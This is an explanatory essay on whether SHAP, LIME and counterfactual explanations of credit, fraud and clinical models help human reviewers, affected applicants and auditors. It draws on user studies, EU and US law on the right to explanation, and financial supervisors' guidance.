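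*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed six features, coloured red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

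Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their normal work. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments per condition and let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

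| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Time, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Time, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 66 s | 10.0% |
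| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 s | 9.7% |

When half the payments were fraudulent, showing analysts the score reduced their accuracy to about chance, and adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone.

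At the real fraud rate, the model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations did not improve accuracy further, and TreeSHAP added an average of 16 seconds to each decision. These times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated payment.

The artificial mix of payments may explain the poor results in the earlier test. The analysts were used to seeing mostly genuine payments, and with the score on screen they approved about 77% of the test payments even though half were fraudulent. However, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most.

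Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare, because approving every payment would be right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the revenue lost to wrong decisions. They valued a genuine $100 order at $400, including the customer's future orders. Blocking it cost the retailer $80 on average, because many customers would pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 order cost $300.

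On this measure, LIME had the worst result despite having the highest accuracy. The analysts caught only 39% of the fraud with LIME, compared with 49% with the score alone. The difference in lost revenue was not statistically significant, but the analysts were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 27% with TreeSHAP, compared with 24% with the score alone.

The fake explanations led to decisions about as good as the real ones. The analysts could tell something was wrong with the fakes, because they rated the information much lower and felt less confident. The order of the conditions complicates the comparison, since the analysts saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the fakes last. By then they may have learned to ignore explanations, which would have made them faster. Practice can't fully account for the higher confidence with real explanations, because confidence fell again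 when the fakes appeared.

The experiment included only three analysts, who were all the retailer had. They mostly saw payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain, because the retailer's software handled the clear cases automatically. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was useful. In interviews, they asked for information on how accurate explanations had been for earlier payments.

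### Doctors shown SHAP scores

Some medical studies have found that people make better decisions with explainable AI tools. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, report that lung specialists and other physicians made better predictions about lung cancer patients treated with immunotherapy when they used such a tool. But this improvement doesn't by itself show that the explanations helped, because the model's predictions could account for it.

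In a 2018 study by Lundberg and other researchers, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their unaided judgement. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study did not test the model without explanations, so the improvement may have come from the model's predictions alone.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how 63 surgeons and physicians changed their decisions about ordering blood products before an operation after receiving a model's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The doctors accepted the advice most readily when it included the interpretation. Senior doctors moved an average of 34% of the way towards the model's recommendation with the advice alone, 57% with SHAP scores and 73% with both the scores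 and the interpretation.

The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the decisions were right. When doctors change their decisions to follow the advice more closely, patients benefit only if the advice is better than the doctor's own plan.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports a small study from a project on COVID-19 patients, in which ten experienced clinicians assessed SHAP and two other methods that explained whether a patient needed hospital care. In a thesis from the same project, also based on a small study, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the recommendations 86% of the time although only half of the cases were correctly classified, so they must have followed most of the wrong recommendations. It's unclear how much the explanations contributed, since the clinicians might have followed the same advice without them.

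It is easier to collect reviewers' opinions of explanations than to measure how explanations affect their decisions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a model's prediction, which would be a good result only if the prediction was right. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, however, found that adding explanations did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

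### More confidence without more accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. A reviewer may approve a bad recommendation, or fail to look for a problem because the system has not flagged one. This can happen even when the system gives no explanation for its output. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while incorrect advice lowered it by about 7.

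An explanation could counter this bias by exposing a bad reason for the output. It could also strengthen the bias, because a plausible list of features looks like evidence that the output is right. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but gave no more attention to the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. Their reports of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much they looked at them.

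Unjustified confidence weakens human review because doubt often leads a reviewer to look again or ask a colleague. Suppose a bank's reviewers get 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong and escalate every case they are unsure about. If they feel confident about 40% of their wrong decisions, 120 of the errors get a second look. If an explanation multiplies the odds of feeling confident in a wrong decision by 1.58, about 97 do. The reviewers' first decisions are as accurate as before, but about 23 more errors go through without a second look.

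This harm is plausible, but the fraud studies did not measure it directly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. To demonstrate the bias, they would need to show that explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment felt more confident with explanations but did not escalate significantly fewer payments. The results do show that a bank can't use its reviewers' confidence as evidence that their oversight works, even where the law requires a human reviewer.

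The timing of an explanation may matter too. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-assisted diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, using different kinds of explanation, including some from large language models. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, and people relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view. A bank's fraud system could require analysts to enter a provisional decision before it shows the explanation. That would take more time, so the bank might do it only for a sample of cases or the most expensive ones.

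### Developers looking for faults

The case for explanations is stronger when the user's job is to find faults in the model. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

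The same paper describes a less obvious fault in a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model was right about 94% of the time on test posts from the same source, partly because it had learned from irrelevant words such as those in email headers. On religious and atheist websites, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of those words scored lower on the original test, at 89%, but reached 69% on the websites. Most volunteers who compared LIME explanations of the two models picked the better one, whereas anyone choosing by the original test scores would have picked the worse one.

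A person could recognise these faults at a glance, and in the wolf experiment the researchers had planted the fault themselves. A credit model with 200 correlated features would be harder to check. But a developer can test an explanation before acting on it, so a misleading one need only waste some time. If a fraud model gives large scores to a field that staff fill in only after confirming a fraud, the developer can check when the field gets its value, remove it and retrain the model. A fraud analyst with a minute to decide on one payment can't run that test.

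## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

An applicant who is refused a loan has only what the lender tells her, and she can't test an explanation as a developer can. The law sets a minimum for what the lender must tell her, but the main rules in the EU and the US don't prescribe a method. The lender may use SHAP, LIME or neither, as long as it gives her the required information.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

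The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people that computers make without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22(3), she can usually also give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers long disagreed about whether these provisions gave people a right to an explanation.

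The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

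A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK needed to know. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. For CK to check the result, the agency would also have to supply scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. But the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it, because people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

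The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exemption for trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

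These rules may still apply to a lender even if an employee confirms each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that it covers more cases than the GDPR, because the credit assessment only has to involve automated processing. A bank that uses such processing therefore owes applicants an explanation even if a loan officer makes the final decision. It must explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Applicants can also ask for human intervention, give their views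 and request a review.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a third right. It lets people ask an organisation what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies when the organisation used the output of a system listed in Annex III of the Act, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring but leaves out fraud detection, so a customer whose card payment the bank has blocked would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

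It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

According to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. A firm could object that Section 1 contains the rule that makes Annex III systems "high-risk", and that Article 86 has nothing to cover until that rule applies. An applicant could reply that the legislature chose which sections to postpone and didn't include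 Article 86. The wording slightly favours the applicant but doesn't settle the matter.

Article 86 may not matter for loans, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. It matters more when software ranks a job applicant and a recruiter then rejects them, because the GDPR may not cover a decision that a person really made.

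### Specific reasons in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders have had to explain credit refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse action notice that either states specific reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

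Several points in Regulation B's official commentary matter for attribution scores. The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. To pick the reasons, it may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed. The choice of comparison can change which reason comes first.

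In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from giving reasons for their decisions. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that use them must be able to check their accuracy. It warned that this might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

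According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the CFPB withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remained. A lender that sends an applicant the wrong reasons because SHAP ranked them wrongly could still be breaking the law, but it now has less official guidance on how much checking is enough. Some states are adding their own duties, and a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

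### One refusal, three explanations

The lender's formula, 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD, is simple enough to use for testing whether explanations meet these duties. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 45 and counts debt of £9,000 or more as high. The applicant, who owns her home, has a missed payment and high debt, so she scores 70.

| | Missed payment | High debt | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
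| SHAP score | +40 | +20 | 0 |
| LIME score (w = 0.25) | +46 | +26 | 0 |
| Her result if only this were different | 20, approved | 40, approved | 70, refused |

The SHAP and LIME lists both show her which data the formula used. Conditional SHAP might not, because it can give weight to features the model never uses, such as home ownership here. Such a list would be hard to defend as an account of the principles "actually applied", or of the factors a US lender actually scored. With 200 features, any list short enough to read would also leave out most of the data. A counterfactual includes only what would have to change, so one about debt wouldn't mention the missed payment.

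The lists are easy to misread. If the applicant paid off her debt, her score would fall from 70 to 40 and the lender would approve her. But if she subtracts SHAP's 20 points for debt from 70, she gets 50, which is still above the limit, so she may conclude that paying it off wouldn't help. LIME's 26 points lead to the right conclusion here, but with a wider neighbourhood its score for debt is also 20, and she would make the same mistake. The counterfactual "we would have approved you if you had owed less than £9,000" needs no arithmetic, and the lender can check it by running the model once.

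If the missed payment is a clerical error, both lists show her which entry to dispute, but the counterfactual about debt doesn't. None of the three explanations includes the limit of 45, the source of the lender's data or whether an employee looked at her case, so the lender would have to add these details to describe the procedure.

Under the US duty, by contrast, "missed payment" and "high debt" are specific reasons, and either list would produce them in this case. The counterfactual about debt would leave out a principal reason, so it might satisfy a court in Vienna but could be an inadequate notice in the United States. A US notice doesn't have to tell the applicant that paying off some of her debt would be enough. For other models, a list of reasons can be badly wrong, since SHAP can give a score of zero to features that decide the outcome.

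A better letter would combine the two. It could tell her that the lender refused the loan because of a missed payment in March and debt of £9,000 or more, and that it would have approved her if either had been different. It could also name the credit agency that supplied the data, enclose a copy and explain how to get an employee to review the decision. SHAP could help the lender choose the reasons, but the applicant wouldn't need to see the scores.

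### Who chooses the counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two things an applicant might want to do. She may want to change her circumstances so that the next decision goes her way, which researchers call recourse, or to contest this decision because she thinks it was wrong.

For recourse, a rejected loan applicant needs counterfactuals about things she can change, such as her debt. If she wants to contest the decision, the useful counterfactuals are often about things she can't change and the lender isn't allowed to use, such as her race or sex. If a job applicant learns that the employer would have interviewed him had he been white, he has grounds to demand a review, even if another year of experience would also have got him the interview.

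Many counterfactuals can be true at once, and the organisation usually chooses which to show. A lender that wants to avoid complaints can show the one least likely to prompt them, such as one about debt. Software that looks for the smallest change still depends on someone's judgement, because someone has to decide whether £500 less debt is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment.

Disclosing every relevant counterfactual becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Huang and Grote describe a case in which being white or being a man would not have helped a rejected applicant, but being both would have. Ruling out this kind of discrimination requires testing combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. Two yes-or-no characteristics require three tests, five require 31 and ten require 1,023.

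Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. This would reduce the lender's control over what applicants learn. Applicants would still miss some discrimination, because a model that uses their district as a proxy for ethnicity gives the same answer whatever ethnicity they enter.

### Evidence that the decision was wrong

An applicant may understand the reasons for a decision and still have no argument against them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) shows why explanations often don't give people such an argument, even when their intuitions about lending are right.

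Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to a rejected applicant. If two people that similar ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the rejection.

LIME has a similar limit. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's chance of approval. If a larger loan should never help, and LIME's surrogate fits the model closely enough, the model must be inaccurate for some case near hers, but its prediction for her may still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a counterfactual variant of Shapley values even less suitable, because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for cases far from hers.

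They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Wrong data.** If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting it lowers the applicant's score from 70 to 20. She needs to see her data and have the lender rerun the model.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** A lender could train 100 models that differ only in choices such as the random seed. If 70 refuse her and 30 approve her, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
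- **Evidence the model didn't consider.** A signed contract for a better-paid job might show that she can repay, even if the model has no field for it.

The 30% describes how the lender picks a model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If she is too risky, all 70 models that refuse her are correct. But the split shows that the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

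Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to such evidence. The argument is strongest for wrong data, because the Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that people can obtain their data to check that it is correct. A right to know how 99 other models would have decided is much more speculative. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training those models would cost money, and that letting applicants query a model could expose company secrets.

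They also require stronger evidence than Huang and Grote, who ask only whether it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. By this weaker standard, a suspicious LIME score or counterfactual can be useful without proving anything. That seems fairer to an applicant, who can't be expected to prove her case before anyone has reopened the file.

### Useful reasons or "regulatory fiction"

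Górski argues that technical explanations give consumers a "regulatory fiction": the lender formally complies, but the applicant learns nothing she can use. Developers designed these methods for their own work, and lawyers in earlier studies were unsure how to interpret the output of such tools. Górski wants lenders to give a justification instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the decision. We expect the same of judges, and we assess their reasons against the law and the evidence without examining the mental processes behind the decision.

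Some courts have accepted very limited explanations. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, a global explanation that may not fit the individual case. The Court of Justice's judgment in CK's case appears to require more, because it held that the explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism.

Research may not help lenders much. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what European law requires of explanations. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

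Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model itself. This objection fits LIME, which relies on a surrogate model. It fits exact SHAP scores less well because they are computed from the model's own outputs, though they may not answer the applicant's question. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model.

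The law doesn't require a full account of the model, which is the best reply to these critics. The Court of Justice rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions because they would not help CK. A lender can meet much of its duty with accurate reasons, a well-chosen counterfactual and a copy of the data, even if nobody can follow all of the model's several hundred decision trees. This answers the complaint that black-box models can never be explained to consumers, but a lender that sends only a SHAP chart still falls short of its duty.

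Górski's alternative also carries a risk, because a persuasive justification can be further from the truth than a list of scores. Górski suggests that large language models could write the justifications, with logical rules as support because these models sometimes produce false statements. An applicant would find it hard to tell a well-written false reason from a true one. The statement that CK's data had received "equal weighting" was easy to read, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was contrary to the facts.

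## Attribution scores as audit evidence

An applicant who is refused credit has to rely on what the lender tells her, but an auditor can ask for the model, the data and the records. To approve the lender's credit model, the auditor must establish that it is sound, that it doesn't discriminate unlawfully, that it still works, and that it is the model the lender uses. SHAP and LIME can help establish each of these points, but they can't prove any of them.

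| What the auditor must establish | What SHAP or LIME output can show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sound | Large scores for features that ought to be irrelevant | Accuracy on later cases, a comparison with a simpler model, and reruns with one feature changed |
| It doesn't discriminate unlawfully | Features that may account for a gap between groups | Approval and error rates for each group, and a legal judgement about any gap |
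| It still works | Features whose scores have shifted since the last validation | A comparison of predictions with real outcomes |
| It is the model in use | Whether the scores add up to the output on record | Reruns of stored live cases on the audited copy |

When checking a model's soundness, an auditor can use the scores mainly to find things to test. If debt has surprisingly small scores, the auditor can run the model twice for each past applicant, once with her real debt and once with £1,000 more, and count how often the estimated risk falls. For 100,000 applicants that takes 200,000 runs, about as many as a single KernelSHAP explanation can require.

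The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the model still works, because neither method uses real outcomes. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate at every level of estimated risk. With the same background data, every application would get the same SHAP scores as before, although the model would be badly wrong. An auditor would find the problem by comparing last year's estimates with last year's defaults. But defaults take months to appear, and a shift in the scores can give an earlier warning, though it may only mean that different people are applying.

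The auditor can check that the audited model is the live one by running the audited copy on the inputs from a random sample of stored decisions and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. If the two models differ on 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. The check works only if the team under audit couldn't have edited the records.

### What supervisors ask for

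Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of explanation methods. Explanations can be unfaithful or unstable, and may not hold for a wider population. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible.

They would still let financial firms use some models that fall short of a supervisor's explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its shortfall would have to be small. In return, the firm would accept safeguards:

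- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent
- continuous monitoring, tighter control of data and more human oversight
- automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw a high-impact model quickly if it proves faulty

The paper suggests restricting models that help set a bank's minimum capital to certain exposures, or setting a floor on the capital figure they produce.

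Most of these safeguards would work even if every explanation were wrong, which makes the proposal easier to defend. Human oversight is the weak one because the fraud-review experiments found that explanations could raise reviewers' confidence without making them more accurate. The models also have benefits worth protecting. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that more accurate credit models reduce both mistaken refusals and loans to people who can't repay them.

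According to the same Financial Stability Institute paper, existing rules create the most demand for explanations where good ones are hardest to produce. Supervisors want the strictest checks on the riskiest models, and a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating.

Models bought from suppliers add to the difficulty, because a supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a firm may have to validate such a model with the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

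In July 2025 the IAIS, the insurance supervisors' association, published a paper on supervising AI. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, the IAIS wants insurers to give meaningful explanations of outcomes, especially those that affect customers or solvency. If the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited, insurers could consider a simpler model. If they can't explain a very complex system well enough, they should consider extra controls and document them. The IAIS also expects auditors and supervisors to get fuller technical information than policyholders, so a chart made for a customer would not be enough for an audit.

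The 2023 draft of guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, went further by explicitly expecting validators to make sure that the relevant people could understand a model. The final version, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Giving people a list of SHAP scores doesn't show that they understand the model. A better test would be to ask them to predict what the model will do when an input changes, then run it to check their prediction.

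### New guidance in the United States

US supervisors have moved towards fewer fixed expectations. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and bought-in models, and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that they can still criticise a bank when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

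The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk, which had called for a judgement on whether a model was explainable enough for its use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as an example of how to set such a standard, so their account of US rules is now out of date.

The April guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published on 4 November, covers most of what the guidance excludes. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, documentation and internal audit, and bases the strength of a bank's controls on the harm a failure could cause.

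The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the principles in the April guidance still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. A credit model made of decision trees, the kind banks most often explain with SHAP, therefore falls mainly under the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the new framework includes explainability among the factors a bank could use to rate a system's risk. The new framework creates no new requirements either.

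Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on 23 November. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports its three main complaints: the OCC ignores the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, leaves out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

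The complaint about borrowers is the strongest. The framework acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain and that banks' legal duties are unchanged, but it leaves banks to work out what follows from that. The complaint about boards is only partly right. The framework says a board "may" set an appetite for AI risk and name the people accountable, though it doesn't require either. The OCC positions criticized as inconsistent are compatible, though a bank could easily find them confusing. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and doesn't require a separate risk appetite, but it allows a bank to set one.

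In an August response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026) also asked regulators to bring generative and agentic AI back under the model-risk guidance. The same guidance would then cover both kinds of system, but it would still be unenforceable.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, although Article 13 applies to credit scoring only from December 2027. That article requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output.

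Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to consider when interpreting the output.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't mention SHAP or LIME, or require a post-hoc explanation. A SHAP chart might be part of the information a provider supplies under Article 13. It is much weaker evidence of compliance with Article 14, which concerns people's ability to oversee the system. To test whether the chart helps reviewers do that, an auditor could add cases with known model errors to their queue and count how many errors they catch with and without it.

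### When the firm under audit supplies the explanation

In most of these arrangements, the firm under examination prepares the explanation. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* that this makes it unsuitable as evidence. By "adversarial" they mean that the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

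- Many different explanations fit the same decision, and there is no agreed way to tell which is right.
- The firm under audit chooses which explanation to present.
- The firm's interests differ from the auditor's.
- The auditor therefore can't count on the explanation to reveal a problem.

The lender's formula supports the claim that many explanations fit one decision. SHAP gave the missed payment 40 points against one reference case and none against another, and LIME's score varied with the width of the neighbourhood. But the claim is weaker for simple models. Without the formula's joint term, SHAP and LIME would agree if they used the same reference case. The auditor can also remove some of the variety by asking a specific question, such as "What would the model do if her debt were £1,000 lower?", which has one answer for a given model and applicant.

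How much control a bank has over the attribution scores an auditor sees depends on the auditor's access to the model. If the bank sends a finished report, it has already chosen the method, the background data, the feature encoding and the examples. If the auditor can run the model, the bank loses most of that control. A bank that bought its model may be unable to offer such access, and the supplier may then make these choices instead. Internal validators usually have access, but they work for the bank.

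Conflicting interests are common but not universal. A bank loses money if its credit model is wrong, so its developers and validators both want to find errors that cause losses. Their interests diverge from an outside auditor's when an honest answer could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a profitable model. This can matter even if the bank is honest, because an employee who has seen several lists of attribution scores may pick the most convenient one without realizing it.

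Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can make its explanations look harmless.

The argument justifies distrusting reassuring explanations more than it justifies ignoring all explanations. If the bank could choose which list of scores to submit and still submitted one that put an applicant's district first, the auditor has good reason to investigate, because the bank had a strong incentive to submit a different one. The scores could still be wrong, so the auditor should check them against the model. A list with nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the bank might have submitted it even if there was a problem.

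### Fixing the method in advance

A supervisor could prescribe one version of SHAP, a set of reference cases, the feature encoding and the software version before the bank computes any scores. Auditors could then reproduce the scores, and two banks could no longer give different reasons merely because they picked different settings.

A fixed rule would answer much of the complaint about choice, but SHAP can give relevant features a score of zero, and under a fixed rule it would do so every time. The bank would also still choose the model. Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, so a bank that knows the rule could choose the one that looks better under it.

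Common reference data are also hard to choose. Suppose the supervisor uses a national sample of loan applicants. If a lender specialises in people with past missed payments, missed payments would top nearly every customer's list, because its customers differ from the sample in the same way. A sample of the lender's own applicants would better show what separates one customer from another, but the supervisor would need to check how the lender drew it. One solution is to require both samples and have the auditor draw the one from the lender's applicants.

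Fixed rules are useful if auditors must work from reports. An auditor who can run the model has better options, such as directly testing its accuracy, how its output changes when the inputs change, and how its results differ between groups. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that other mechanisms can often achieve the aims of a legal duty to explain.

### Discrimination and the limits of a list

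Laws against discrimination generally distinguish two situations, which EU law calls direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify the rule. The closest US term for indirect discrimination is disparate impact.

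A list of scores is poor evidence for either. A high score for ethnicity would be alarming, but lenders rarely give their models that feature. A low score proves little, as the example with the matching district showed. It also doesn't indicate whether a lender had a good business reason for using the district.

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether post-hoc explanations could establish an initial case of discrimination as EU law defines it. They concluded that the methods can't guarantee the insights they produce, and so are useful in many cases but not as the only means of ensuring that a high-stakes model is fair. They also found EU non-discrimination law inadequate for algorithmic decisions, so better explanations alone would not be enough.

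Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since 21 July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact. The CFPB had already stopped using the concept in its supervision and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. SHAP scores are of little use in finding such evidence because they describe a model's output, not what its developers intended.

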